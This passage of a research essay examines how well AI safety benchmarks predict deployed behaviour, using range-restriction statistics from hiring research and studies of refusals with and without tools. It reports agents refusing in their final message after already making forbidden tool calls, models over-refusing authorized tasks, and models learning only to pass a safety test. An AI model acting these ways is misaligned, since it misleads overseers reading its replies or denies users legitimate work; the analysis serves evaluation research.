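If Petri's ranking had no correlation with behaviour in use, the agreement of 0.97 between the tests would limit WildChat's correlation with behaviour in use to about 0.23. If Petri's correlation were 0.50, WildChat's would be between about 0.29 and 0.69. So the two tests largely succeed or fail together at predicting behaviour in use, but their agreement doesn't show whether they succeed.

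A lower correlation between two benchmarks is even weaker evidence that both predict performance on a particular job. At 0.79, the average in Zhu's data, one could be useless for predicting that performance while the other predicted it with a correlation of 0.61.

Tests can also agree because they share the same weaknesses. A hospital might get the same ranking of models from two chat-based safety tests, even though neither test gives the models access to patient records. Artificial Analysis runs all twelve of Zhu's benchmarks with the same software, and AI judges often grade safety tests. Predicting scores on Zhu's economic benchmarks from other scores is not the same as predicting how well models do paid work. Hardy and colleagues, like Zhu, say that their results don't establish how models perform in deployment.

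Sheahan and Carroll could see how often each kind of failure occurred in real ChatGPT conversations with five OpenAI models. For each of 18 kinds of failure, they ranked the models by their failure rate on WildChat and by their failure rate in real use. The correlation between the two rankings averaged 0.57.

That figure is much more relevant than 0.97 to a buyer or regulator, but the drop from 0.97 doesn't measure how much less accurately tests predict real use. The five models all came from one company, and each ranking covered a single kind of failure, often a rare one. Both of these would lower the correlation even if WildChat were an excellent guide to deployment.

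## How the range of models compared changes the correlation

A test separates very different models more easily than similar ones, so its correlation with behaviour in use depends partly on which models a study includes. Sheahan and Carroll could count real failures for only five models, all of which OpenAI had released and so had presumably judged safe enough for the public. Employers have long had the same problem when checking whether a hiring test predicts job performance, because they can rate only the people they hire.

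Suppose a mill gives 200 applicants a mechanical test and hires the 50 with the highest scores. A year later, those workers' test scores correlate .30 with their supervisors' ratings. The mill has no ratings for the other 150 people. If the test works, many of them would have done the job badly, and their low scores and poor ratings would have raised the correlation. So .30 understates how well the test helps the mill choose among applicants.

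Karl Pearson published a correction for this effect, range restriction, in 1903. In modern notation it is

R = rU / √(1 + r²(U² − 1))

Here r is the correlation among the hired workers and R is the estimate for all applicants. U is the standard deviation of the applicants' scores divided by that of the hired workers' scores. Hiring the top quarter makes U about 2, so

R = (0.30 × 2) / √(1 + 0.09 × 3) = 0.60 / 1.13 = 0.53

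On this estimate, test scores account for 28% of the variance in performance among applicants, compared with 9% among the workers the mill hired.

The formula assumes that performance rises with test scores in a straight line and varies equally around that line at every score. It also assumes that the mill hired strictly by test score. The mill can check this last assumption against its hiring records, but it can't check the other two for low scorers because it never hired them.

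### The General Aptitude Test Battery

Researchers often don't know U either. The U.S. Employment Service used a set of tests called the General Aptitude Test Battery when referring job seekers to employers. The psychologist John Hunter pooled 515 studies of how well the tests predicted success at work. The data showed how much scores varied among the workers in each study, but not among the applicants for their jobs. Hunter combined the workers from all the studies to represent the national workforce, which he treated as the applicant pool for every job.

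In the National Academies' *GATB Validities* (1989), a committee of the National Research Council rejected that assumption. It noted that highly educated people tend not to apply for minimum-wage jobs, so the applicants for any one job are more alike than the workforce as a whole. Scores on the cognitive tests had a standard deviation of 53.0 across all jobs, but only 45.6 to 49.7 within each of five job families. The average standard deviation within a study was 42.2, so Hunter's approach gives a U of about 1.26, while the job families give 1.08 to 1.18. Even a job family covers a wide range of jobs, so the true figure could be lower. The committee had no data on actual applicants and chose not to correct for range.

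The committee also assumed that supervisors' ratings had a reliability of .80, where Hunter had assumed .60, and a higher reliability calls for a smaller correction. Hunter estimated the overall validity of the cognitive tests at .47. The committee estimated it at .22, using 264 newer studies with lower observed correlations. Applying the committee's correction to Hunter's studies gives about .28, so roughly three quarters of the gap comes from the difference in corrections and the rest from the difference in data.

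Range restriction can't explain why the newer correlations were lower, since scores in the newer studies varied slightly more. The committee also ruled out changes in the mix of jobs and the type of criterion, and called the decline a mystery. Across all 755 studies, it put the average validity at about .30, with about 90% of jobs between .20 and .40. Its position is close to the conditional view. It accepted that validity carries over to jobs nobody has studied, but wanted researchers to keep running validation studies because validity varied between jobs and had fallen over time.

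### Decades of overcorrection

The old estimates remained in use after the report. In a widely cited 1998 summary, Schmidt and Hunter gave cognitive tests a validity of .51, based on Hunter's analysis. In 2022, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues argued in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* that psychologists had been overcorrecting for range restriction for decades. They acknowledged that they had used the faulty methods themselves and taught them to students.

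Their main argument concerns two kinds of study. In a predictive study, researchers test applicants and later collect ratings of those the employer hired, so they can calculate U. In a concurrent study, they test current employees, so they have no applicant scores to compare. Meta-analysts usually calculated U from the few predictive studies and applied it to every study. One European meta-analysis of cognitive tests used an average U of 1.61, estimated from a minority of its studies, even though 78% of its studies were concurrent. Applying this U and correcting for unreliable ratings raised the average correlation from .29 to .62.

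Such a large correction is seldom right for current employees, because their employer usually hired them on some other basis, such as an interview. In that case, the standard deviation of their test scores shrinks only to

√(1 − ρ²(1 − s²))

times its original size, where ρ is the correlation between the test and whatever the employer used to hire. The symbol s is the standard deviation of that other measure among the people hired, as a fraction of its value among applicants. If the employer hires the top half of applicants on the other measure, s is about .60. Correlations of around .50 were the highest that Sackett and colleagues could find between different kinds of selection method. With ρ = .50, test scores keep 92% of their spread, and U is 1.09. If the employer had hired the top half on the test itself, U would have been 1.67. The same observed correlation of .30 would rise to .32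 in the first case and .46 in the second.

Some meta-analysts estimated U from the share of applicants that employers hired, which also exaggerates U. Sackett and colleagues checked this method against SAT scores at 174 colleges, where they had data on both applicants and enrolled students. The colleges made offers to 62% of applicants on average. If they had considered only the SAT, that rate would imply a U of 1.54, but the actual average was 1.2.

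After removing or replacing the corrections they considered unsound, and in some cases adding newer data, they arrived at much lower validities:

| Selection method | 1998 estimate | Revised estimate | Value that 90% of true validities exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | .51 | .42 | .18 |
| Job knowledge test | .48 | .40 | .23 |
| Work sample | .54 | .33 | .21 |
| Cognitive ability test | .51 | .31 | .13 |
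| Unstructured interview | .38 | .19 | −.01 |

The 1998 figure for cognitive tests started from an observed correlation of .28 in jobs of medium complexity. Correcting for unreliable ratings raised it to .36, and correcting for range restriction raised it to .51. Omitting the range restriction correction accounts for .15 of the drop, and the other .05 comes from including jobs at every level of complexity and adding other sets of studies.

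Apart from unstructured interviews, these methods still have positive validity in at least nine settings out of ten, so the weak claim of validity generalization still holds. But their ranking has changed since 1998. Cognitive tests tied with structured interviews then and are now well behind them. The gap comes from the choice of studies. A newer meta-analysis raised the estimate for structured interviews, while a broader set of jobs and studies lowered the one for cognitive tests. The old range corrections don't explain the gap, because they inflated both 1998 estimates by about 40%, and without them the two would still be nearly level, at .36 and .37.

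### The replies

Oh, Le and Roth (2023), in *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*, disputed the claim that range restriction is usually mild among current employees. They argued that the basis for hiring could plausibly correlate with the test at up to .90, and that hiring 30% of applicants or fewer is not extreme. They also said that Sackett and colleagues' method greatly underestimates the effect of range restriction.

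In an invented example, a test has a validity of .40 among applicants. The employer hires the top half on an interview score that correlates .50 with the test and .40 with later performance. Among the people hired, the test's validity falls to .31, even though their test scores keep 92% of their spread. Pearson's formula raises this only to .34, because the interview also selected for qualities that the test misses, and the spread of test scores doesn't reflect that part of the selection.

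Sackett and colleagues accept corrections based on sound data. When the data are missing, they prefer an estimate that is slightly too low to one that may be far too high. They also made a generous estimate for cognitive tests, assuming less reliable ratings and the most range restriction they considered plausible, and got .36. Their case against .51 is strong because, by their account, Hunter's figure required a U of 1.5, while later studies of the same test battery had a U of 1.06. The case for exactly .31 is weaker, because leaving out a correction amounts to assuming that U is 1.

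The dispute continues. *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring* (Cucina and Hayes) argues that a lower validity for cognitive tests leads to several paradoxes. *In defence of cognitive ability testing* (Kulikowski, Cucina, Oh and colleagues, 2025) defends the continued use of the tests in hiring and admissions. But *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023) lowers the validity estimate again, to .22, based on studies from this century.

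*A Longitudinal Meta-Analysis of Range Restriction Estimates* (Steel and Fariborzi, 2024) suggests a reason for the decline. It analysed 649 correlations from the General Aptitude Test Battery and the Wonderlic, another test of mental ability, over four periods. Applicants for the same occupation have become more alike in their scores, and Steel and Fariborzi attribute this to rising education and to employers who demand degrees. Corrections for range restriction based on recent applicants are minimal in about 75% of cases. In the most extreme comparison, the share of variance in performance that the tests explain fell from 42.3% to 2.6%, equivalent to a drop in the correlation from .65 to .16.

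If that explanation is right, many of the low recent figures need no correction. An employer whose applicants all have similar degrees has to choose among those applicants, so the right correlation is the one for that group, even though the test would work better on the whole population.

### Choosing among similar models

The mill knew the correlation in a narrow group and wanted to know it for a wide one. A company buying an AI model has the opposite problem. It may know how well a benchmark predicts other results across a whole leaderboard of weak and strong models, but it needs to know how well the benchmark predicts them within the shortlist of similar recent models it is choosing from.

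Pearson's formula works in this direction too, with U below 1. Among Zhu's 96 model configurations, the average correlation between two benchmarks was 0.79. If the scores on a company's shortlist vary half as much as on the leaderboard, U is 0.5:

(0.79 × 0.5) / √(1 − 0.62 × 0.75) = 0.54

| Spread of scores on the shortlist | Expected correlation | Pairs of models that both benchmarks put in the same order |
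|---|---|---|
| Same as the leaderboard | 0.79 | 79% |
| Half as wide | 0.54 | 68% |
| A quarter as wide | 0.31 | 60% |

These figures are inferred from a formula, not measured on real shortlists, so they depend on the formula's assumptions. They also treat Zhu's rank correlation as an ordinary one, which makes little difference here. Still, a company with a very narrow shortlist would do only slightly better by following the benchmark than by tossing a coin.

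The benchmark predicts scores on the other benchmark equally accurately in all three rows, with a typical error of about 0.61 of a leaderboard standard deviation. The correlation falls because the differences between models shrink while the error stays the same.

For the same reason, a researcher can raise a benchmark's correlation without improving the benchmark. Suppose a benchmark has a correlation of 0.30 with success at work among ten recent models. The researcher adds ten older models that are three standard deviations worse on both measures, and among which the correlation is also 0.30. The correlation across all 20 models is about 0.78, but the benchmark is no more useful to a buyer choosing among the recent ten.

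Evaluators could avoid much of this confusion by also reporting how much the outcome changes with the score and how large the typical error is. For example, a ten-point rise on a benchmark might go with a six-point rise in the share of tasks completed, with a typical error of four points for each model. A two-point lead on the benchmark would then predict a lead of only 1.2 points in tasks completed. Given the errors for both models, the model with the higher benchmark score would complete more tasks in about 58% of such pairs. If the assumptions behind Pearson's formula hold, these figures are the same whether evaluators calculate them from a leaderboard or a shortlist.

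Settings can also look different only because the range of models compared differs. In the earlier example, the benchmark's correlation with safe behaviour averaged 0.50 across ten hospitals. If one hospital's models varied half as much in their scores, its expected correlation would be about 0.28, even if its wards and software were the same as the others'. Someone studying whether the benchmark works in hospitals should treat that difference as an artefact and correct for it, but 0.28 is the relevant figure for the hospital choosing a model from its own shortlist.

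### Release date and saturation

Release date is probably one of the main reasons leaderboard scores vary so much, since newer models tend to do better on everything. In Zhu's data, release date accounted for about half of the variation in the largest factor. When Zhu removed the part of each benchmark score that release date could predict and repeated the factor analysis, the largest factor's share of the common variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%.

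The 95% interval for that drop of 14.9 points runs from −5.3 to 32.7, so the data are also consistent with no drop. The estimated drop was 24.1 points when Zhu counted each base model once instead of including every reasoning setting, and 16.5 points among 58 configurations with known training compute. All three estimates are in the direction expected from range restriction, but they come from overlapping data and don't establish the size of the effect. Even after the adjustment, only one dimension was stronger than random data would produce, so the general factor reflects more than when developers released their models.

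Another of Zhu's results allows a rough estimate of what this means for a buyer. Release timing and model scale alone predicted 46% of the variance in scores on the four economic benchmarks. If the same were true of any two benchmarks that correlate at 0.79, and timing and scale affected both in the same way, the correlation among models of the same age and size would be

(0.79 − 0.46) / (1 − 0.46) = 0.61

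A buyer who also sets a minimum score or a maximum price would probably narrow the range further.

Zhu notes that comparing models from the same release window removes the trend in scores over time, and that buyers choosing between contemporary models need such a comparison. But that trend includes real progress. A company deciding whether to replace a two-year-old model with a new one is comparing models from different release windows, so the correlation for the whole leaderboard is more relevant.

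Score spread also disappears when a benchmark saturates, meaning that it no longer separates the best models. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 60 widely used benchmarks, which found that 29 had high or very high saturation, 14 of them very high. Saturation affected 54.5% of benchmarks more than five years old and 42.9% of those less than two years old, so replacing an old benchmark with a recent one often doesn't help. The paper stresses that scores can bunch together well below 100%, and that saturation depends on which models an evaluator compares. A benchmark that is saturated for the leading models may still separate smaller ones well.

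When scores bunch together, random error makes up more of the differences between them. Suppose that error accounts for 5% of the variance in a leaderboard's scores. If a shortlist has half the spread, its total variance is a quarter as large, so the same amount of error makes up 20% of it. With a quarter of the spread, error makes up 80%. On a test the size of GPQA, with 448 questions, the margin of error on the difference between two models that score 88% and 90% is about four percentage points. The margin would be somewhat smaller if both models tended to miss the same questions, but a two-point lead would still be weak evidence that one model is better.

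Pearson's formula can't correct for a saturated benchmark. If two models both answer nearly every question correctly, their scores don't show which would do better on harder work, and the linear relationship that the formula assumes doesn't hold near the top of the scale. A buyer choosing between them needs a harder test or a trial on its own tasks.

### Safety tests and unreleased models

Data on safety tests usually come from a narrow group of models, because evaluators can observe behaviour in ordinary use only for models that developers chose to release. If developers base that choice partly on safety tests, a useful test can seem to predict that behaviour poorly. This too is an inference from the hiring case.

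Suppose a developer trains many candidate models, and scores on its safety test correlate 0.60 with how safely the candidates would behave in use. If the developer releases only the 30% with the best scores, the correlation among released models will be about 0.36, and if it releases only the top 10%, about 0.29. An auditor who compared the released models' test scores with incidents in use might conclude that the test adds little and recommend dropping it. The developer would then start releasing models that the test had been screening out.

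To correct for this, the auditor would need to know how much scores varied among all the candidates, including the rejected ones. Developers may have those scores, but outsiders generally don't. Without them, the possible corrections cover a wide range. Sheahan and Carroll found an average correlation of 0.57 between failure rates on public chats and in real use across five released models. If scores had varied twice as much among all the candidates OpenAI considered as among those five, the corrected correlation would be about 0.81. If they had varied only 10% more, it would be 0.61. Both figures would still be uncertain because they are based on only five models.

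An auditor who assumed the larger value could make the same mistake as the meta-analysts. Developers also consider capability, cost and timing when deciding what to release, so a particular safety test may have had little influence. In that case, U is probably close to 1, and the low correlation is mostly real. As in the interview example, however, selection on other evidence about safety can lower a test's correlation by more than the spread of its scores suggests.

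Unlike employers, AI developers can take a model that fails a safety test and train it further until it passes. If the extra training makes the model behave better generally, it improves both the score and the outcome the score is meant to predict. But if the model learns only to do well on the test, its score is no longer a good guide to its behaviour. Test scores would then correlate poorly with behaviour among released models because the test itself had become a poor predictor, and correcting for range restriction would overstate its predictive value.

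A developer can't tell from deployment records alone whether a test no longer predicts behavior or has already screened out the worst models. It could get better evidence by running rejected versions, and versions from before and after the extra training, through the same realistic tasks in a sandbox. If the rejected versions behave much worse there, the test has been screening out worse models. A mill could get the same evidence about a hiring test only by employing people it expected to do badly.

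A regulator assessing one model needs its failure rate rather than a correlation, but choosing models by their test results can distort the measured failure rate too. Suppose a developer tests 20 versions of a model on 1,000 prompts each, and every version has a true failure rate of 1%. By chance, the best version will fail on only about five prompts. If the developer releases that version and reports its test result, the regulator will see a failure rate of about 0.5%, half the true rate.

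## Whether refusing in conversation means acting safely with tools

Researchers can study the effect of giving a model tools by experiment, sending it the same harmful request with and without them. In these experiments, models consistently behave less safely with tools, so a regulator who relies on chat tests will underestimate the risk. It is less clear whether the models that are safest in chat are also the safest with tools, which a buyer choosing between them needs to know.

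For the hospital and bank cases at the start, Gupta and colleagues wrote 2,304 prompts, half of them harmful, about finance, healthcare, education and law. Each request appears in plain chat, with tools, and with tools plus jailbreak-style pressure. Adding pressure had less effect than adding tools. It raised Qwen's rate of unsafe tool calls on requests it had refused in chat from 52% to 66%, but Llama's rate stayed at 23%.

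### When a refusal fails to carry over

Those percentages are what Gupta and colleagues call conditioned divergence:

conditioned divergence = requests refused in chat that lead to an unsafe call with tools / all requests refused in chat

Dividing by the number of refusals, rather than by all requests, stops a model from looking better just because it refuses less. Llama refused 292 of the 384 harmful requests in chat, and about 67 of those led to an unsafe call with tools. Mistral 7B refused 167, and about 48 of those led to an unsafe call. Mistral's failures look rarer as a share of all 384 requests (12.5% against 17.4%), but only because it had fewer refusals that could fail. Llama does better when failures are divided by refusals, at 23% against Mistral's 29%.

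The two models' percentages still aren't fully comparable. Mistral probably refused the more blatant requests, so its 29% is based on a different set of requests from Llama's 23%.

The published rates also make it possible to work out what happened to the requests that each model did not refuse in chat:

| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe with tools, if refused in chat | Unsafe with tools, if not refused in chat |
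|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 62% |
| Mistral 7B | 44% | 29% | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 23% | 48% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% | 24% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 14% |

All five models were less likely to make an unsafe tool call when they refused the same request in chat. For Llama, the risk was roughly half as high. Chat refusals therefore help predict how a given model will act, but they are far from a guarantee.

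### Whether the order of models holds

Comparing models with each other is harder. From most to fewest chat refusals, the order is Llama, Qwen, Command R, Gemma, Mistral. From fewest to most unsafe calls, it is Command R, Gemma, Llama, Mistral, Qwen. If d is the difference between a model's two ranks, the rank correlation is

1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)] = 1 − (6 × 22) / (5 × 24) = −0.10

Leaving out Qwen changes the correlation to 0.40, and leaving out Mistral changes it to −0.60. With five models, only a perfect match or an exact reversal would be statistically significant. Llama's position is also unstable, because it made unsafe calls on 29% of harmful requests in the main results but on 45% to 61% in the smaller samples that Gupta and colleagues used to study the models' internals. Using the higher figures would lower the correlation to between −0.5 and −0.6.

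Two larger comparisons had very different results. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open-weight models on AgentHarm, a public set of harmful tasks for agents. The models' refusal rates in chat and with tools had a rank correlation of 0.24, with a 95% interval from about −0.56 to 0.81. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models that can read images. A typical request shows a pickpocket at work and asks how to do it. On average, the models failed to refuse 32% of such requests without tools and 38% with them, but their order barely changed, with a rank correlation of 0.95.

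The difference between 0.24 and 0.95 is probably not due to chance, since it is nearly three standard errors. One likely cause is that seven of Rodríguez and colleagues' eight models refused at least 89% of the requests in chat, so the chat test could hardly separate them. With tools, their refusal rates ranged from 10% to 79%.

The kind of tool may matter too. The tools in Takehi and colleagues' study only inspect the image, for example by zooming in or reading text, and the harmful output is still a written answer. In the other two studies, the harm is an action such as moving money. Rankings may hold when tools only supply information but change when tools let the model act. Testing this would require giving the same models both kinds of tool.

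### What tools change

Rodríguez and colleagues added the parts of an agent's setting one at a time. Averaged over their eight models, refusal rates changed as follows:

| Setting | Average refusal rate |
|---|---|
| Plain chat | 92% |
| System prompt describes an agent with tools, but there are none | 94% |
| Tools visible, but the model must answer in prose | 69% |
| Tools visible, and the model must use them | 53% |

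Telling a model that it was an agent made little difference. Much of the drop came from just showing it the tools. Some of the drop could be an artefact of the scoring, because the researchers used an AI judge for the settings without tools and checked for specific tool calls in the others.

A more general worry is that different wording affected the results, since Gupta and colleagues' tool prompts name the tools. Other experiments suggest that wording doesn't explain the whole effect. Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, gave two models identical prompts and rules in 1,500 simulated financial scenarios. Neither model broke a rule in text, but violations reached 85% with tools. Takehi and colleagues varied the tools and the style of instructions separately. Tools raised the failure rate by about four percentage points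 under either style, while the style changed it by at most half a point. Replacing the zoom tool with a fake one that returned the original image made almost no difference, so what the models saw through the tool did not cause the increase.

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Specifications Matter*, trace much of the problem to formatting. Developers usually describe tools to a model in a structured, code-like format. With the full agent prompt, including these descriptions, Llama 3.1 8B refused 3% of harmful requests, compared with 58% in chat. The researchers also measured a refusal signal, a pattern in the model's internal activity that is normally stronger for harmful requests than for benign ones. When they compared one request of each kind, the signal was stronger for the harmful one 93% of the time in chat and 74% of the time with the structured descriptions. Rewriting the same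 descriptions as plain text raised that figure to 89%.

Gupta and colleagues also found that the refusal signal was weaker with tools in four of their five models, and that unsafe calls were more likely when it was weaker. But restoring the signal to its chat level prevented only 13% to 34% of unsafe calls in four models. It prevented 90% in Gemma, almost always because the model stopped calling tools. The weaker signal therefore explains only part of the gap. Rodríguez and colleagues found that information about harm remains in the models' activity when tools are present, but that the models need a stronger indication of harm before they refuse.

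This suggests a practical remedy, which Pan and colleagues tested by having each model first judge the request using plain-text descriptions of the tools, and then act with the usual ones. The average refusal rate on AgentHarm rose from 24% to 71% across four models, including GPT-5.4-mini.

### Refusing and acting in the same run

An agent can also refuse in words after it has already acted. *Mind the GAP* measures how often this happens. It separately scores whether the model's final message refuses and whether the model attempted a forbidden call. The models had tools in every run, although Gupta and colleagues describe the study as a comparison of chat with tools. The study tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek V3.2, GLM-4.7, Grok 4.1 Fast and Kimi K2.5 on 42 harmful scenarios in pharmaceuticals, finance, education, employment, law and computer infrastructure. There were 13,533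 usable runs.

When the system prompt encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 ended 266 runs with a refusal, but in 211 of them (79%) it had already made a forbidden call. The figure for Claude was 7%. Some of these models may have looked up the data, recognized the problem and declined to pass it on, which is better than leaking it. But in a real hospital, the query would already have reached the patient records, and a supervisor who read only the reply would think nothing had happened.

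With a neutral system prompt, Claude avoided forbidden calls in 80% of runs, and the other models did so in 21% to 33%. According to the study, most of Claude's lead came from avoiding tools, since it made no calls in 74% of runs. In runs with at least one call, each of the six models avoided forbidden calls only 11% to 24% of the time.

That comparison is a little unfair to Claude, because making no call is often the right response to a harmful request. It would be a fault only if Claude also avoided tools on legitimate work. Command R, the safest model in Gupta and colleagues' study, seems to have that fault, since it called a tool on 40% of benign requests, compared with 83% for Llama.

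### The system prompt as a moderator

The operator's instructions change these results so much that a safety score means little without them. *Mind the GAP* compares a neutral system prompt with one that tells the model to check that an action is authorized, and one that tells it to call tools first and proactively. The table gives the share of runs without a forbidden call:

| Model | Neutral | Safety instructions | Encouraged to use tools |
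|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 95% | 74% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33% | 57% | 24% |
| GPT-5.2 | 31% | 73% | 16% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30% | 64% | 25% |
| GLM-4.7 | 23% | 60% | 15% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21% | 38% | 50% |

Safety instructions helped every model, but the gains ranged from 15 to 42 percentage points. The models' ranking also changed with the prompt. The ranking under the neutral prompt had a correlation of 0.66 with the ranking under safety instructions, but only 0.26 with the ranking when the prompt encouraged tool use. GPT-5.2 came second in one case and fifth in the other. DeepSeek improved when encouraged to use tools because it then made about half as many calls, though the reason for that drop is unknown.

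On the conditional view, the system prompt is a moderator whose effect depends on the model. Gupta and colleagues' results show why an evaluator can't estimate that effect from a test with a neutral prompt. Gemma and Mistral both had a conditioned divergence of 0.25 under a neutral prompt, but explicit safety instructions cut Gemma's to 0.03 and Mistral's only to 0.23. These figures come from roughly 80 refused requests per prompt for Gemma and 55 for Mistral, so Mistral's true change could be anything from a drop of about 18 points to a rise of 14. Pan and colleagues saw a similar contrast, though. Adding a safety prompt raised refusals from 11% to 46% for Qwen3-8B, but only from 39% to 43% for GPT-5.4-mini.

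Software around the model can have an even larger effect. Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Act or Refuse*, gave GPT-4o and GPT-5 a tool for refusing and a prompt that invited a safety check before each action. Without any retraining, refusals of harmful AgentHarm tasks rose from 0% to over 90%. However, refusals of benign tasks also rose, from 0% to 19% for GPT-4o and 24% for GPT-5.

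Instructions also affect safety in ordinary chat. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on claude.ai, where the system prompt contains safety instructions, than through the company's programming interface without a system prompt. A business that builds on that interface can't assume its product will be as safe as the public app.

### Newer models and real tools

Gupta and colleagues tested models that are small or old by current standards, and newer versions have replaced most of the models in *Mind the GAP*. The best matched evidence on more recent models comes from Takehi and colleagues. With tools, the share of harmful requests that models failed to refuse rose from 21% to 26% for Claude Opus 4.7, from 27% to 31% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 15% to 17% for GPT-5.4. These increases are much smaller than the gaps in the studies of harmful actions, but the tools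 in Takehi and colleagues' study could do much less damage than the tools in those studies.

Newer models' actions look far safer. *AGENTBOUNDARY* (Yang, Mi and colleagues, 2026) pairs tasks that use the same tools and workflow. In each pair, one task looks routine but requires an unauthorized action, while the other looks risky but is allowed.

| Model | Behaved safely on unauthorized tasks | Completed authorized tasks |
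|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 99.9% | 40.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.5% | 28.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 99.5% | 58.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 83.6% | 55.9% |

The first three models almost never took an unauthorized action, but they left between 41% and 71% of the authorized tasks undone. A hospital that looked only at the safety scores might buy an agent that won't do much of its legitimate work. The agent framework mattered here too. GPT-5.5 completed 36.6% of the authorized tasks in OpenClaw and 28.1% in Codex, with almost no difference in safety. Yang and colleagues did not include a chat version of the tasks, so their results can't show whether refusals in chat have become a better predictor of what models do with tools.

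The tools in these studies are also simulated. Gupta and colleagues recorded the calls without executing them, the mock tools in *Mind the GAP* returned data without checking permissions, and Yang and colleagues had a language model simulate the environment. A real hospital's access controls would block some of the forbidden calls. But most of the tests involve a single request, while a real agent may take many steps and read documents that contain hostile instructions. The rates could therefore be too high or too low for any particular workplace, even without the forecast errors that arise in agentic use.

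Successive versions of a model can also perform similarly in chat but differently with tools. Anthropic describes Claude Sonnet 5 as comparable overall to Sonnet 4.6 in its general safeguards tests. In Claude Code, the company's coding agent, Sonnet 5 refused malicious cyber requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but it also refused legitimate ones more often.

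## Whether results hold for other users, languages and institutions

Even a test with the right tools and system prompt may involve people unlike those who will use the product. Doctors might write the questions in a medical benchmark, while the product's users are patients who don't know which symptoms matter. Employers have a related problem when they give one test to applicants from different groups, and psychologists have studied since the 1960s whether such a test predicts performance equally well for each group.

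### Employment tests and different groups

A test shows differential validity if its correlation with performance differs between groups. It shows differential prediction if the groups have different regression lines, which give the expected performance at each score. The second can occur without the first. Suppose scores and performance both have a standard deviation of 10 points in each group:

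| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 50 | 40 |
| Average performance | 50 | 45 |
| Correlation | .30 | .30 |
| Expected performance | 35 + 0.3 × score | 33 + 0.3 × score |

An employer who uses Group 1's line for everyone expects a Group 2 applicant with a score of 45 to perform at 48.5. Group 2 applicants with that score actually average 46.5, so the employer overpredicts their performance by two points. If Group 2's average performance were 49 instead of 45, the correlation would still be .30, but the employer would underpredict their performance by two points and turn away people who would do as well as those it hired.

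In AI, the groups are the models' users, such as English and Swahili speakers. A benchmark might rank models equally well for both groups, even though a line fitted to English data predicts fewer failures in Swahili than actually occur.

*Racial/Ethnic Differences in the Criterion-Related Validity of Cognitive Ability Tests* (Berry, Clark and McClure, 2011) pooled samples totalling more than 1.1 million people. Cognitive tests correlated .33 with performance for White and Asian test takers, .30 for Hispanic test takers and .24 for Black test takers. The gap between the correlations for Black and White test takers was only .03 in employment and .04 in education, but .17 in the military.

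Roth, Le and colleagues (2014), in *Differential Validity for Cognitive Ability Tests in Employment and Educational Settings*, argue that range restriction could explain the two smaller gaps. If an employer applies one cutoff and one group has lower average scores, the people it hires from that group span a narrower part of the group's range. Using real scores from applicants for administrative assistant jobs, they calculated that if an employer hired the top 80%, the standard deviation of scores among those hired would be 75% of its original value for White applicants and 64% for Black applicants.

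Roth and colleagues cite a 1979 calculation in which the true validity is .50 for both groups, average scores differ by one standard deviation, and the employer hires 40% of White applicants. The observed correlations would then be .31 for White workers and .23 for Black workers. This gap, which comes only from range restriction, is larger than the gaps found in employment and education. In their simulations, however, range restriction couldn't account for the military gap. They conclude that the data can't establish differential validity, but this doesn't show that there is none.

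Most studies have found that cognitive tests overpredict Black workers' job performance. Berry and Zhao (2015), in *Addressing Criticisms of Existing Predictive Bias Research*, still found this after dealing with objections to the earlier methods. For Hispanic workers, *Challenging conclusions about predictive bias* (2021) estimates the overprediction at .04 to .20 standard deviations, depending on the corrections. It disputes a study by Berry and colleagues that had reached a substantially different conclusion.

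*Underprediction of performance for US minorities using cognitive ability measures* describes an exception. In a sample of 972 employees at a garment manufacturer, a cognitive ability test correlated more strongly with performance for Black employees than for White ones, and a common cutoff would have underpredicted Black applicants' performance. *Differential prediction generalization in college admissions testing* (Aguinis, Culpepper and Pierce, 2016) compared predictions of first-year grades in samples from 176 colleges and found that the differences between groups varied from sample to sample. A college therefore can't assume that another college's finding about fairness applies to its own students.

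Overprediction doesn't prove that a test is fair. If supervisors underrate one group, a test will seem to overpredict that group's performance even when its predictions are accurate.

### A medical chatbot and its users

The best evidence on lay users of AI comes from a randomized trial with 1,298 adults in the UK, which Bean, Payne and colleagues ran in late 2024 and reported in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026). Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache, and agreed on the best course of action for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed conditions that could explain the symptoms.

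Participants read a scenario as though it were happening to them, chose an action and named the conditions they had considered. Some had to consult GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
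| Simulated users with a model | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| Real users with a model | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

Real users of the chatbots chose the right action about as often as the control group did, but the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

The transcripts show where the models' knowledge failed to reach users. A relevant condition came up in about 69% of conversations, compared with 95% when the models were given the full scenario. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user began with only part of the necessary information, and in only 7 of those 16 the user mentioned further symptoms later. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of the suggestions were right. Of the conditions that users finally named, 39% were right, which is little better than picking from the suggestions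 at random.

Some of the gap may come from the scoring. An answer counted as correct if it included at least one relevant condition, so a model that lists several has more chances to be right. Users named only 1.3 conditions on average.

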